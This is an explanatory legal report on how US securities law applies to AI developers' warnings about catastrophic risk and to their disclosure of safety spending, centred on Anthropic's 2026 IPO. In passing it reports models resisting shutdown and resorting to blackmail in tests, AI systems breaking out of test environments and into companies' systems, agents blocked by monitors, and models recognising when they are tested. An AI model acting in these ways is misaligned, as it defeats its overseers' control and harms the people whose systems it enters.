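A risk warning can mislead investors, most obviously when it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Federal appeals courts disagree about when that wording breaks the law. The rules on who is liable are clearer. A company that sells shares with a materially false registration statement is liable even if everyone involved acted honestly, but its directors and underwriting banks can avoid liability by proving that they investigated properly. No court appears to have applied these rules to a warning about catastrophic AI risk.

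### Liability for the registration statement

Section 11 of the 1933 Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, covers untrue statements of material fact. It also covers the omission of material facts that the rules require or that readers need to keep the rest from misleading them. The test applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November 2026. Buyers need not prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually need not have read the document. However, the defendants win if they prove that a buyer already knew the truth.

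Investors can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, every director, and the underwriters, which are the banks that sell the shares to the public. Anthropic's directors include Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust aren't liable under Section 11 merely because they choose most of the board, but people who control a liable company can be liable under Section 15.

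Everyone except the company has a due-diligence defence. To use it, directors and underwriters must prove that, after a reasonable investigation, they reasonably believed the document was true and complete. The standard is the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property. For an AI developer's filing, they would probably need to read the system cards, ask for incident records and question the safety staff. After Evan Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, an underwriter could hardly claim it had no reason to ask about alignment.

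The defence is easier for passages that rest on an expert's authority, because directors and underwriters need only show that they did not disbelieve the expert and had no reasonable ground to. The expert is also liable, but only after agreeing to be named. An outside evaluator such as METR might therefore refuse to let a developer cite its report in a prospectus, even if it was confident in its findings.

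Investors can recover only losses below the offering price. If a misleading statement came to light and Anthropic's shares fell to $60, a buyer who paid the offering price of $83 could claim up to $23 a share, and so could a buyer who paid $111.50 when trading opened. Someone who still holds the shares has nothing to claim while they are worth more than $83. With 980 million shares sold, the theoretical maximum is about $81 billion, but defendants can reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had another cause. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). That becomes difficult once employees and early investors sell other shares into the same market.

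Under the strictest liability rule, investors must sue within a year of when they discovered the misleading statement or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the offering. For Anthropic's offering, that final deadline is in November 2029. Much of the danger Hubinger describes would arrive after that date, because his estimate covers the next decade.

### Sellers' liability and fraud

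Section 12(a)(2) covers the prospectus and spoken statements in a public offering, including what executives tell investors at a road show. To avoid liability for an error, the seller must prove that it didn't know of the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. A buyer who still owns the shares can return them for a refund with interest, less any income received from them and any part of the loss that the seller proves had another cause.

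Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the 1934 Act, applies much more widely. It can cover an annual report, an interview, a system card or a post on X if the statement is connected with buying or selling securities. But investors must prove much more. They must show that the speaker intended to deceive them or, in most courts, was reckless, that they relied on the statement, and that the deception caused their loss. Since 1995, their complaint has also had to state facts that create a "strong inference" of the required state of mind, usually before they can demand internal documents.

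Investors can establish reliance without showing that they read the misleading statement. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court let them presume that the price in an efficient market reflects public statements, so anyone who relies on the price relies indirectly on the statements. Defendants can rebut the presumption by showing that the misstatement did not affect the price.

| | Section 11 | Section 12(a)(2) | Rule 10b-5 |
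|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Registration statement | Prospectus and spoken statements in the offering | Any statement connected with buying or selling securities |
| Who may be liable | Company, signers, directors, named experts, underwriters | Sellers | Whoever made the statement |
| Fault | None needed for the company; others must prove diligence | Seller must prove reasonable care | Investor must prove intent or recklessness |
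| Reliance | Usually unnecessary | Unnecessary | Necessary, but often presumed |
| Final deadline | Three years after the offering | Three years after the sale | Five years after the violation |

### What a cautious forecast protects

In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements such as revenue forecasts. A company generally isn't liable to private plaintiffs for a forecast if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiffs cannot prove that an executive knew the forecast was false. But *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, in the U.S. Code, excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering and covers only companies that already file regular reports. Anthropic could not use the safe harbour for its prospectus, though it can for later annual and quarterly reports.

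Some scholars think the exclusion harms investors. Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the SEC that the exclusion stops nearly all public disclosure of management's projections at the time of an IPO. A developer's projections could show when it expected its models to become much more capable, which would help investors judge its warnings.

Companies going public can still use the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which judges treat a forecast as harmless if specific warnings accompany it. In 1993 a federal appeals court used it to reject a suit by investors in the Trump Taj Mahal casino. The bond prospectus included a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but also detailed reasons why it might not. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that private companies can use the doctrine too, and that the exact standards vary between courts.

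Neither protection helps much with a warning about model behaviour. Both are meant to shield optimistic forecasts, and the statutory definition mostly concerns financial results and management's plans, so a sentence about what a model might do may fall outside it. A warning that hides a past event may also fail to protect other statements. In a 2015 case about Harman International, the federal appeals court in Washington held that cautionary language isn't meaningful if it misleads in light of historical facts.

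### Warning of what has already happened

The leading decision on hypothetical-risk claims is *In re Alphabet* (2021). Google discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. According to the complaint, an internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators and comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. Its parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors warned that privacy problems could damage the company's reputation but did not mention the flaw.

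The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed. It reasoned that a warning that describes a risk only as a future possibility can mislead readers if the risk has already happened. Google had fixed the flaw before it filed the reports, but the court held that the fix did not make the flaw immaterial for a business that depends on users' trust. Alphabet later settled for $350 million without a trial on whether it had deceived anyone.

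The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, although it knew that Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. Two of the three judges let the claim proceed because the wording could suggest that no such misuse had happened. The third, Patrick Bumatay, agreed with Facebook's reading of the warning. The Supreme Court heard argument in the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without a decision.

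The Sixth Circuit appeals court had taken nearly the opposite view in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015). Yum, which owns KFC, had warned that food-safety problems could hurt its business. Shareholders alleged that Yum already knew of tests showing excessive antibiotics in chicken from its Chinese suppliers. The court held that a reasonable investor does not treat a warning about future harm as a report on the present. The decision was unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts in that region, but defendants elsewhere still cite it.

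The Ninth Circuit's view is more convincing when only the company knows about the event. An ordinary reader told that a bridge could collapse would assume it is still standing. But Yum's defenders fairly object that every large company has had some lawsuit, hacking attempt or faulty product, so a rule that treated every "could" as a false denial would produce long lists of trivial incidents.

Anthropic's headquarters are in San Francisco, so Ninth Circuit precedent would govern a federal suit there. A company can avoid much of this dispute by disclosing that a risk has already materialized. SpaceX did so when it warned that investigations of Grok could lead it to lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", as quoted in Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*.

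### Silence and opinions

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone cannot support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule on false statements and half-truths. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international shipping rule was about to curb demand for it. Shareholders argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to discuss the threat. Under the Court's ruling, investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

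The Court noted that Section 11 differs because it expressly covers the omission of facts that a company had to disclose. If Item 105 required SpaceX to warn that Grok might resist shutdown, buyers in its IPO could sue over the omission even if nothing in the prospectus concerned the subject. Shareholders who rely on Alphabet's or Meta's ordinary annual reports usually have no such claim. For an established company, saying nothing can therefore be safer in private litigation than giving a vague warning, although the SEC can still take action.

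*Omnicare* (2015) governs statements of opinion in a registration statement. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about what it knew or how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful might mislead investors if it had never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite.

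The Court did not require companies to disclose every disagreement. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company could leave out the doubts. Whether a company could leave out an AI researcher's dissent would likewise depend on the researcher's seniority and expertise, and on how many colleagues shared the researcher's view.

### "Models could resist shutdown"

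Suppose a developer's prospectus warns that its models "could" resist shutdown when they have already done so in tests. Investors would cite *Alphabet* to argue that the warning was misleading, because the company knew about the resistance and "could" suggested that it had not happened. They would also argue that retraining the model did not erase that history, just as Google's repair did not. In an IPO, they would not have to prove that anyone chose the word dishonestly.

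The developer's best reply is that investors already had the information. Anthropic, for example, had published its blackmail results in 2025, so another sentence about them in a filing would hardly have changed the total mix of information available to investors. The developer could add that the tests used fictional scenarios, and that the risk to shareholders is a model resisting shutdown in real use, which had not happened.

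The developer would probably win if it had published the results prominently. That is not certain, because the shareholders' claim in *Facebook* survived even though the Guardian had reported Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data in 2015. The developer would probably lose in the Ninth Circuit if it had withheld serious results, or if a model had resisted shutdown in a customer's system. Anthropic's risk of liability looks small because its final prospectus apparently described the behaviour as having already occurred.

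### "We have strong safeguards"

This sentence is about the present, so protections for forecasts don't apply. A company that used the sentence after a serious breach would argue that "strong" is puffery, vague praise that judges assume no sensible investor relies on. It could also argue that strong safeguards sometimes fail, and that a break-in during a test is weak evidence about the safeguards on products customers use.

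Investors would have a stronger case if the company had made a specific statement. In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, a New York judge in 2024 rejected the claims about the company's general cybersecurity risk factor. But he let a fraud claim proceed over a statement on its website that described particular password and access controls, because the SEC alleged that employees knew those controls were badly deficient. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so the allegation never went to trial.

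A developer that wrote "our test environments have no access to the internet" after the break-ins of 2026 would therefore be much more exposed to liability than one that called its safeguards strong. A general claim like the second is harder to judge when the company's own staff are reporting that its controls do not work. Under *Omnicare*'s reasoning, even "we believe our safeguards are strong" implies that someone checked and did not find them weak. Anthropic took the safer course by disclosing four break-ins and warning that its safeguards might be inadequate.

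### A prospectus milder than its authors

Seven weeks before the public filing, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that repeating the staff's language would give hostile lawyers a signed admission that Anthropic's product might be catastrophically dangerous, but that softening it would leave the company's head of alignment science publicly contradicting the filing. The article suggested that softening the language might expose the company more, and predicted that Anthropic would describe the risk of extinction in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. Anthropic did some of that, but also used the word "existential".

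The investors' best case rests more on Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan than on his estimate of the chance of extinction. The estimate is a personal guess, but whether the company has a plan for controlling the systems it intends to build is closer to a fact about its business. Anthropic did write that it might fail to develop safety measures in time, but investors could call that a half-truth if it had no adequate plan at all. The company could not dismiss Hubinger as a lone junior employee, because he leads the relevant work.

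Anthropic's best defence is that it disclosed the concern, including that people within the company shared it, and never gave a reassuring estimate that an omitted fact could contradict. Hubinger's post was also public well before anyone bought shares in the offering, so it is poor evidence of concealment and may defeat the claims of buyers who had read it. This defence is probably strong enough against claims about the extinction forecast itself. Investors would also struggle to explain what they had lost from a catastrophe that had not occurred, unless news about the danger had pushed the shares below $83.

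Investors suing over the prospectus would have a much stronger case if internal messages showed that the people who signed it thought the risks were worse than they had ever said publicly. Jacob Coxon claimed that executives voiced fear in private and softened it for the press. If a court found that true, and found the gap large enough to matter, the directors' due-diligence defence would fail, because it requires them to prove that they believed the prospectus was complete.

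### Exaggerated danger and exaggerated safety

Critics who call the warnings marketing allege the opposite fault. They argue that a company that says its technology might end the world is boasting about its power. The closest precedents are the SEC's "AI washing" cases, in which companies overstated their use of AI.

In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made misleading claims about their use of AI. Delphia had claimed to feed clients' data into its investment algorithms when it had not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about its drive-through ordering product. Presto claimed that the product removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders needed human help. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder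 of Nate, a shopping app. He had raised more than $42 million on claims of automation while, according to the prosecutors, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

These precedents apply quite well to exaggerated claims of safety. A developer that claimed to run a test before every release but skipped it would be making a checkable false statement, as Delphia did. The precedents apply poorly to exaggerated claims of danger, because a prediction about future systems can't be checked in the same way and a plaintiff would have to prove that the speaker did not believe it. Insincerity would be hard to argue in Coxon's case because he gave up his job over his warning.

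Buyers would also struggle to show a loss, because a false alarm would normally lower the share price, which benefits them. It might instead cheat people who sold too cheaply, and Rule 10b-5 protects sellers as well. A buyer would have to argue that the alarm raised the price by implying extraordinary capabilities. State of AI expresses doubt about this marketing theory on the grounds that companies spend money to suppress alarming headlines before a road show.

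### The lawsuits so far

Charles River Associates' *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) reports a growing number of class actions accusing public companies of misleading statements about AI. No securities suit over Anthropic's or SpaceX's warnings about catastrophic risk or model behaviour was publicly known by 4 December 2026. The absence of a suit is weak evidence in Anthropic's case, because its shares had traded for only about two weeks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* draws on the registration statement, and the pending cases it covers all concern copyright and the use of online data.

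In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX under consumer protection laws, not securities law, accusing it of falsely marketing Grok and X as generally safe, according to The News International's *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures* (2026). The case concerns sexual images made without people's consent. If the states obtain internal documents that contradict SpaceX's public statements, shareholders could try to use them too.

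A suit by Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, contains allegations closer to catastrophic risk. Kim alleges that the company dismissed him in September 2025 for repeatedly raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* He says he warned executives that releasing Grok without proper safeguards virtually guaranteed unlawful acts and could help spread weapons of mass destruction. He also alleges that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, tried to avoid a legally required audit in Europe and told him that "AI will kill us all anyway". Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when the report appeared, and no court has tested the claims. If Kim proved them, investors could ask why SpaceX's prospectus contained no such warning.

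### Employees who report to the SEC

Kim sued under California's whistleblower law. Federal securities law protects a narrower group. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The act also bars employers from retaliating against people who report to the SEC, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that this ban does not cover someone who complained only inside the company. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who complain internally about shareholder fraud, mainly at public companies. It has therefore probably covered Anthropic's employees since the company's listing.

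Both laws protect an employee who warns about a dangerous model only if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken securities law, for example by hiding the danger from investors. A post on X like Coxon's does not count as a report to the SEC.

SEC Rule 21F-17 also bars anyone from obstructing such reports, including through confidentiality agreements. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had broken this rule. They alleged that its agreements made employees waive their right to whistleblower payments and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to disclose such information, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. No public SEC case appears to have followed.

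Being private would not have exempted OpenAI from the rule. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. Covering private companies matters because employees of a private AI developer may be the only people able to tell the SEC that investors have received a false account of a model's behaviour.

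### Mandatory arbitration

Shareholders with small losses usually sue as a class, since few would pay a lawyer to recover a few hundred dollars. The SEC stopped blocking share sales over arbitration clauses in September 2025, reasoning that the Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce such clauses and that its own job was to ensure disclosure, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer*.

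SpaceX was the first major company to use the new policy in an IPO. Its bylaws send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration in Houston if that court lacks jurisdiction, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. State courts may hear Section 11 claims, so those stay in the Texas court, but Rule 10b-5 claims go to arbitration because only federal courts may hear them. Shareholders must bring their claims individually in both places, although SpaceX may combine them. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the scheme copies nearly everything in federal litigation except the class action. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* adds that shareholders must pay the company's legal fees if their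 claim is found frivolous.

Supreme Court decisions strongly support the ban on class actions in arbitration. The ban in the Texas court is more vulnerable, because the Federal Arbitration Act does not protect waivers outside arbitration. Investors can also cite Section 14 of the 1933 Act, which voids any term that makes a buyer waive compliance with the Act. SpaceX can respond that, under a 1989 Supreme Court decision, Section 14 protects investors' substantive rights but not their choice of forum. The central question is whether a class action is merely procedural when nobody would sue without one.

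Three large public pension systems objected to the arrangement before the IPO, according to Governance Intelligence's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance*. Lawyers quoted in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) expect court challenges and warn that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Anthropic would have more trouble copying the arrangement because it is a Delaware corporation, and many lawyers read a 2025 change to Delaware law as requiring companies to let shareholders bring such claims in at least one court in the state.

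Arbitration would also keep more evidence from the public. Class actions over AI could bring test records and executives' messages into open court, whereas arbitrators usually hear evidence in private. SpaceX's bylaws do not bind the SEC, which can still investigate and sue. The public would then rely mainly on the SEC to learn what SpaceX's executives knew about Grok when they wrote to investors.

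## Why do filings give no figure for safety spending?

Anthropic told investors that safety work is costly, but not how much it costs. Wang and Soni reported that in the September draft of its prospectus, the company said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive AI talent and safety. It could not say what return the safety work would bring, though it believed "the market will reward it". No outlet appears to have reported a dollar amount from the later versions, though one would have been an obvious headline. Accounting rules don't require the number, and the industry has no agreed definition of safety spending. Anthropic has published one related figure, a share of its computing power, but outsiders cannot convert it into dollars.

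### Six per cent of research computing

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the estimate on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which is meant to show the public how fast AI is advancing and how well people oversee it.

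Anthropic called the figure conservative. When computing advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that computing is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips, and that the industry has no standard method.

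News organizations disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. Reuters and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the computing used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes says that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research computing. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts safety's share between 6% and 12% depending on the type of research, which fits the first reading, and that reading is probably correct. If so, safety's share of the computing for other research must have been below 6%, since the average for all research was 6%.

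Ghaffary also describes the work as "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety research. Anthropic screens every action of the roughly 30,000 AI agents on its main internal platform before they carry it out. This screening also uses computing, and it is unclear whether the 6% includes it. The 6% probably excludes the filters that check customers' requests for misuse, because they run on computing that serves customers.

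A single week is also a small sample. The share could fall sharply in a week when a large training run began, even if the safety teams did the same work as before. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if the industry agrees to slow down. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures, but it made the July estimate itself.

### What the accounting rules require

American companies prepare their accounts under standards written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose authority the SEC recognises. Its standard on research and development, ASC 730, generally requires companies to record these costs as an expense when they incur them and to disclose the total for each period. Companies do not have to divide the total by purpose, so a study of why models resort to blackmail and a project to improve their coding go into the same figure.

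Some safety costs don't belong in that total. The cost of running misuse filters for customers would normally count as part of the cost of providing the service, and the salaries of policy staff would count as administrative costs. A company that wanted to report all its safety spending would have to add up amounts from several lines of its accounts.

A second standard, ASC 280, requires companies to report results for each operating segment. A segment is broadly a part of the business whose results the chief executive, or whoever else allocates its resources, regularly reviews. A safety team earns no revenue, so it would rarely qualify. A 2023 update, ASU 2023-07, also requires companies to disclose significant expenses within a segment if they regularly provide those figures to that executive. This applies even to a company with only one segment.

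Under this update, what a developer must publish depends on what it measures internally. If its chief executive received a monthly report on the cost of safety, and the cost was significant, the company would probably have to disclose it. The same could apply if the executive could easily work out the cost from regular reports, such as monthly figures for the computing bill and the share of computing used for safety. A company that doesn't track the cost has no figure to disclose, which gives it a slight incentive not to begin tracking it.

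Starting with their annual reports for 2027, most listed companies must also follow ASU 2024-03, which requires them to break down the main expense lines in a note to the accounts. The categories include employee pay, depreciation and purchases of inventory. Investors will learn how much of a developer's research spending went on pay, but not whether the employees worked on safety. They may learn even less about rented computing, which often fits none of the named categories. Much of its cost may end up in a remainder that the company must describe in words but need not break down into figures.

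### When the SEC would expect more

Item 303 could require a figure if safety costs caused a material change in the results. Suppose a developer's research expenses rose by $2 billion in a year and new safety work accounted for $600 million of the rise. Management would have to explain the increase, and an adequate explanation would almost certainly include the $600 million. If the developer spent the same large amount on safety every year, management would normally not have to explain it.

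Some safety costs never appear as expenses. Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The main cost of such a delay is the revenue the company would have earned by launching sooner. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so a long delay could easily be material. Item 303 might then require management to discuss the delay, but not to publish a total for safety spending.

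In guidance issued in January 2020, the SEC also said it expects companies to define each performance metric in their MD&A, explain how they calculate it, and tell investors why it is useful and how management uses it. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing the change and its effects. The SEC's examples of metrics include total energy consumption and the number of data breaches, so the share of computing used for safety would fit easily.

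The guidance doesn't specify which safety metrics companies should publish, but under it they may need to discuss non-financial measures that management uses to run the business, if they are material to investors. A developer whose executives allocated computing using the share devoted to safety would find it harder to justify leaving that figure out of its filings.

A developer takes less legal risk by publishing a figure for safety spending on its website instead of in its prospectus, where Section 11 would make it liable for a material error even if the error was honest. So even a company that wanted to be open about its safety work might leave out of its prospectus a rough estimate from one week.

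### Why 6% cannot be turned into dollars

Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. In all of 2025, it spent $7.33 billion on them, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The computing and infrastructure totals appear to include both research and the cost of running Claude for customers, whereas the 6% applies only to research.

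If research used half of the $8.95 billion, for example, research computing would have cost about $4.5 billion, and safety's 6% share of that would be about $0.27 billion. The first column of results below shows how this figure changes with research's share of the total. The second assumes that safety's share would double to 12% under a broader definition that included some work serving both safety and capability.

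| Assumed share of computing used for research | Safety computing at 6% | Safety computing at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.13 billion | $0.27 billion |
| 50% | $0.27 billion | $0.54 billion |
| 75% | $0.40 billion | $0.81 billion |

Salaries would add to this, and estimates of safety staff are even less certain. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* It counted 119 at Anthropic. The firm included temporary fellows and people with vague job titles, but probably still missed some staff.

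OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Mint that the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic said its safety work was spread across its main teams and "not siloed into one function". That may well be true, in which case a count of people with "safety" in their job title would miss much of the work.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If each safety employee costs $1 million a year, a round number chosen for simplicity, the 119 people that Glass.ai found would cost about $60 million for six months. If a tenth of all employees worked on safety, they would cost about $265 million over the same six months.

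Adding these salaries to the lowest and highest figures in the table gives an estimated range of about $0.19 billion to $1.07 billion for safety spending in the half-year. Anthropic's total operating expenses for the period were about $17 billion, so safety might account for about 1% to 6% of them. Every assumption behind this range is a guess, so the true figure could lie outside it.

Even a reliable split between research and customers in the July week might not apply to the half-year that ended before it, because Anthropic was growing so fast that the share may have been quite different in the spring. The share of computing use may also differ from the share of cost, since an hour on an old chip costs less than an hour on a new one, and a company may pay for capacity that sits idle.

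### What counts as safety work

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. A model trained to follow instructions more reliably is less likely to delete a customer's files, and customers will pay more for it. But the same training can make a model more willing to help someone who asks for something harmful, as happened with an early version of Claude Opus 4. An accountant could reasonably classify the cost of such training as safety spending, product development or both.

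Researchers who want to slow AI development have proposed ways to separate safety work from capability work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count computing as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to classify doubtful work as capability research. They note that the simplest robust rule would classify everything an AI company does that way, but they reject it partly because it would stop companies from using their remaining computing to improve safety.

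These definitions suit a regulator who wants to limit capability research, because they make it harder to disguise that research as safety work. They suit investors less well, because a definition that excludes all work with a commercial benefit would understate what a developer spends on safety. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computing as negligible, which makes sense for a limit on computing but would leave much of the work done by people out of a spending figure. An investor would learn more from a separate figure for work that serves both safety and commercial purposes.

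The percentage also depends on what it is a percentage of. Dean and Larsen describe a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for filters that check for misuse, with most of the rest serving customers or sitting idle. The other research accounts for 4% of all computing but about 6% of research computing. If the company also counts the filters, it can report 8% of all computing. All three numbers are accurate, and a company would probably prefer the highest.

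### Relabelling and OpenAI's 20% pledge

If investors rewarded companies for high safety spending, companies would probably label some ordinary work as safety work. A test of a model's hacking skill could count as a safety evaluation even if the company also used the result to improve the model. Dean and Larsen warn that a company can misclassify work in this way without explicit deception.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies log each computing job, who ran it and on which chips. Each company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those it had not classified as capability work, and an outside auditor would check the totals. They think companies could still game this basic method, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the error could be as large as the entire share that a company like Anthropic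 uses for safety. Such an audit might expose a false claim that 30% of computing goes to safety, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 3% from 6%.

OpenAI's experience shows how a promise about computing can fail. In July 2023 the company said that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence. It set up a team to do this under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The promise covered only computing that OpenAI had already secured, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing increased tenfold, that share would fall to 2%.

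Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% and had repeatedly refused requests for more. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had secured or how much the team received. OpenAI was private and had made no filing that investors could compare with the promise. A percentage in a listed company's filing would be easier to enforce, but only if the company also defined the total and reported what it had used.

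### How companies report environmental costs

The SEC has required companies to disclose environmental costs since the 1970s. Under Item 101 of Regulation S-K, a company must disclose how complying with environmental rules materially affects its capital spending, earnings and competitive position. It must include material estimates of its capital spending on pollution-control facilities. In 2020 the SEC extended the requirement to disclose the effects of compliance to government regulations in general.

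Environmental spending is also hard to define, since a new refinery unit may both reduce pollution and produce a more valuable fuel. The oil company ExxonMobil has for years published a total for its environmental spending, using definitions from the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body. Readers can look up these definitions and compare one year with the next, although the ambiguity remains. AI developers could agree on a similar convention for safety spending without first settling what safety is.

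The comparison is also weaker because Item 101 covers the cost of obeying the law, whereas much of what AI developers do on safety is voluntary. A developer would have to disclose the cost of complying with a new AI law if the effect was material, but not what it chose to spend beyond that. Voluntary spending is probably a better sign of how seriously a company takes the danger, because its competitors must also pay to comply with the law.

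### Spending and results

Even with an accurate total, investors could not tell whether a developer's models are safe. Anthropic's models behaved better when it began training them on ethical dilemmas, but the new training did not necessarily cost more. A developer may spend less because it has found a better way to make its models safe, or more because its models keep misbehaving.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The model assumes that safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger, so it cannot show whether real spending works, which is what an investor reading a spending figure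 would want to know.

Gan's model shows why a single annual total for safety spending would hide important choices. If a developer takes the extra computing for safety from capability research, new capabilities are delayed and safety researchers have more time before each one arrives. There is no such delay if the computing comes from customers. Two developers could therefore report the same safety spending after making quite different decisions about speed.

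Measures of results come closer than spending figures to what investors care about. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand for further review, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers, according to Business Today. But a low rate of blocked actions might mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed their misconduct. Test scores, unlike spending figures, can also be distorted if models recognise that they are being tested.

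Anthropic's own reporting mostly emphasises results. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses progress towards five broad goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. But Anthropic chose the goals and defined success itself, so readers have much the same difficulty as they would with a spending figure the company had defined.

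A spending figure would probably be most useful if companies calculated it the same way each year and published it alongside incidents and test results. If safety's share of research computing fell from 6% to 2% while break-ins increased, investors would have good reason to question management, even if neither percentage was exact. If the share fell while outside evaluators found fewer problems, the company might have found a cheaper way to do the work.

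## What else must developers publish or report about catastrophic risk?

Investors who want to compare a developer's spending with its incidents and test results must look beyond its securities filings. California and the European Union already require large AI developers to produce documents about catastrophic risk, whether or not they sell shares to the public, and New York and Illinois will do so from 2027. But American rules usually require developers to report an incident only after it causes death, injury or enormous damage, and officials keep the reports confidential. When Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, probably no American disclosure rule then in force required Google to tell anyone.

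### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

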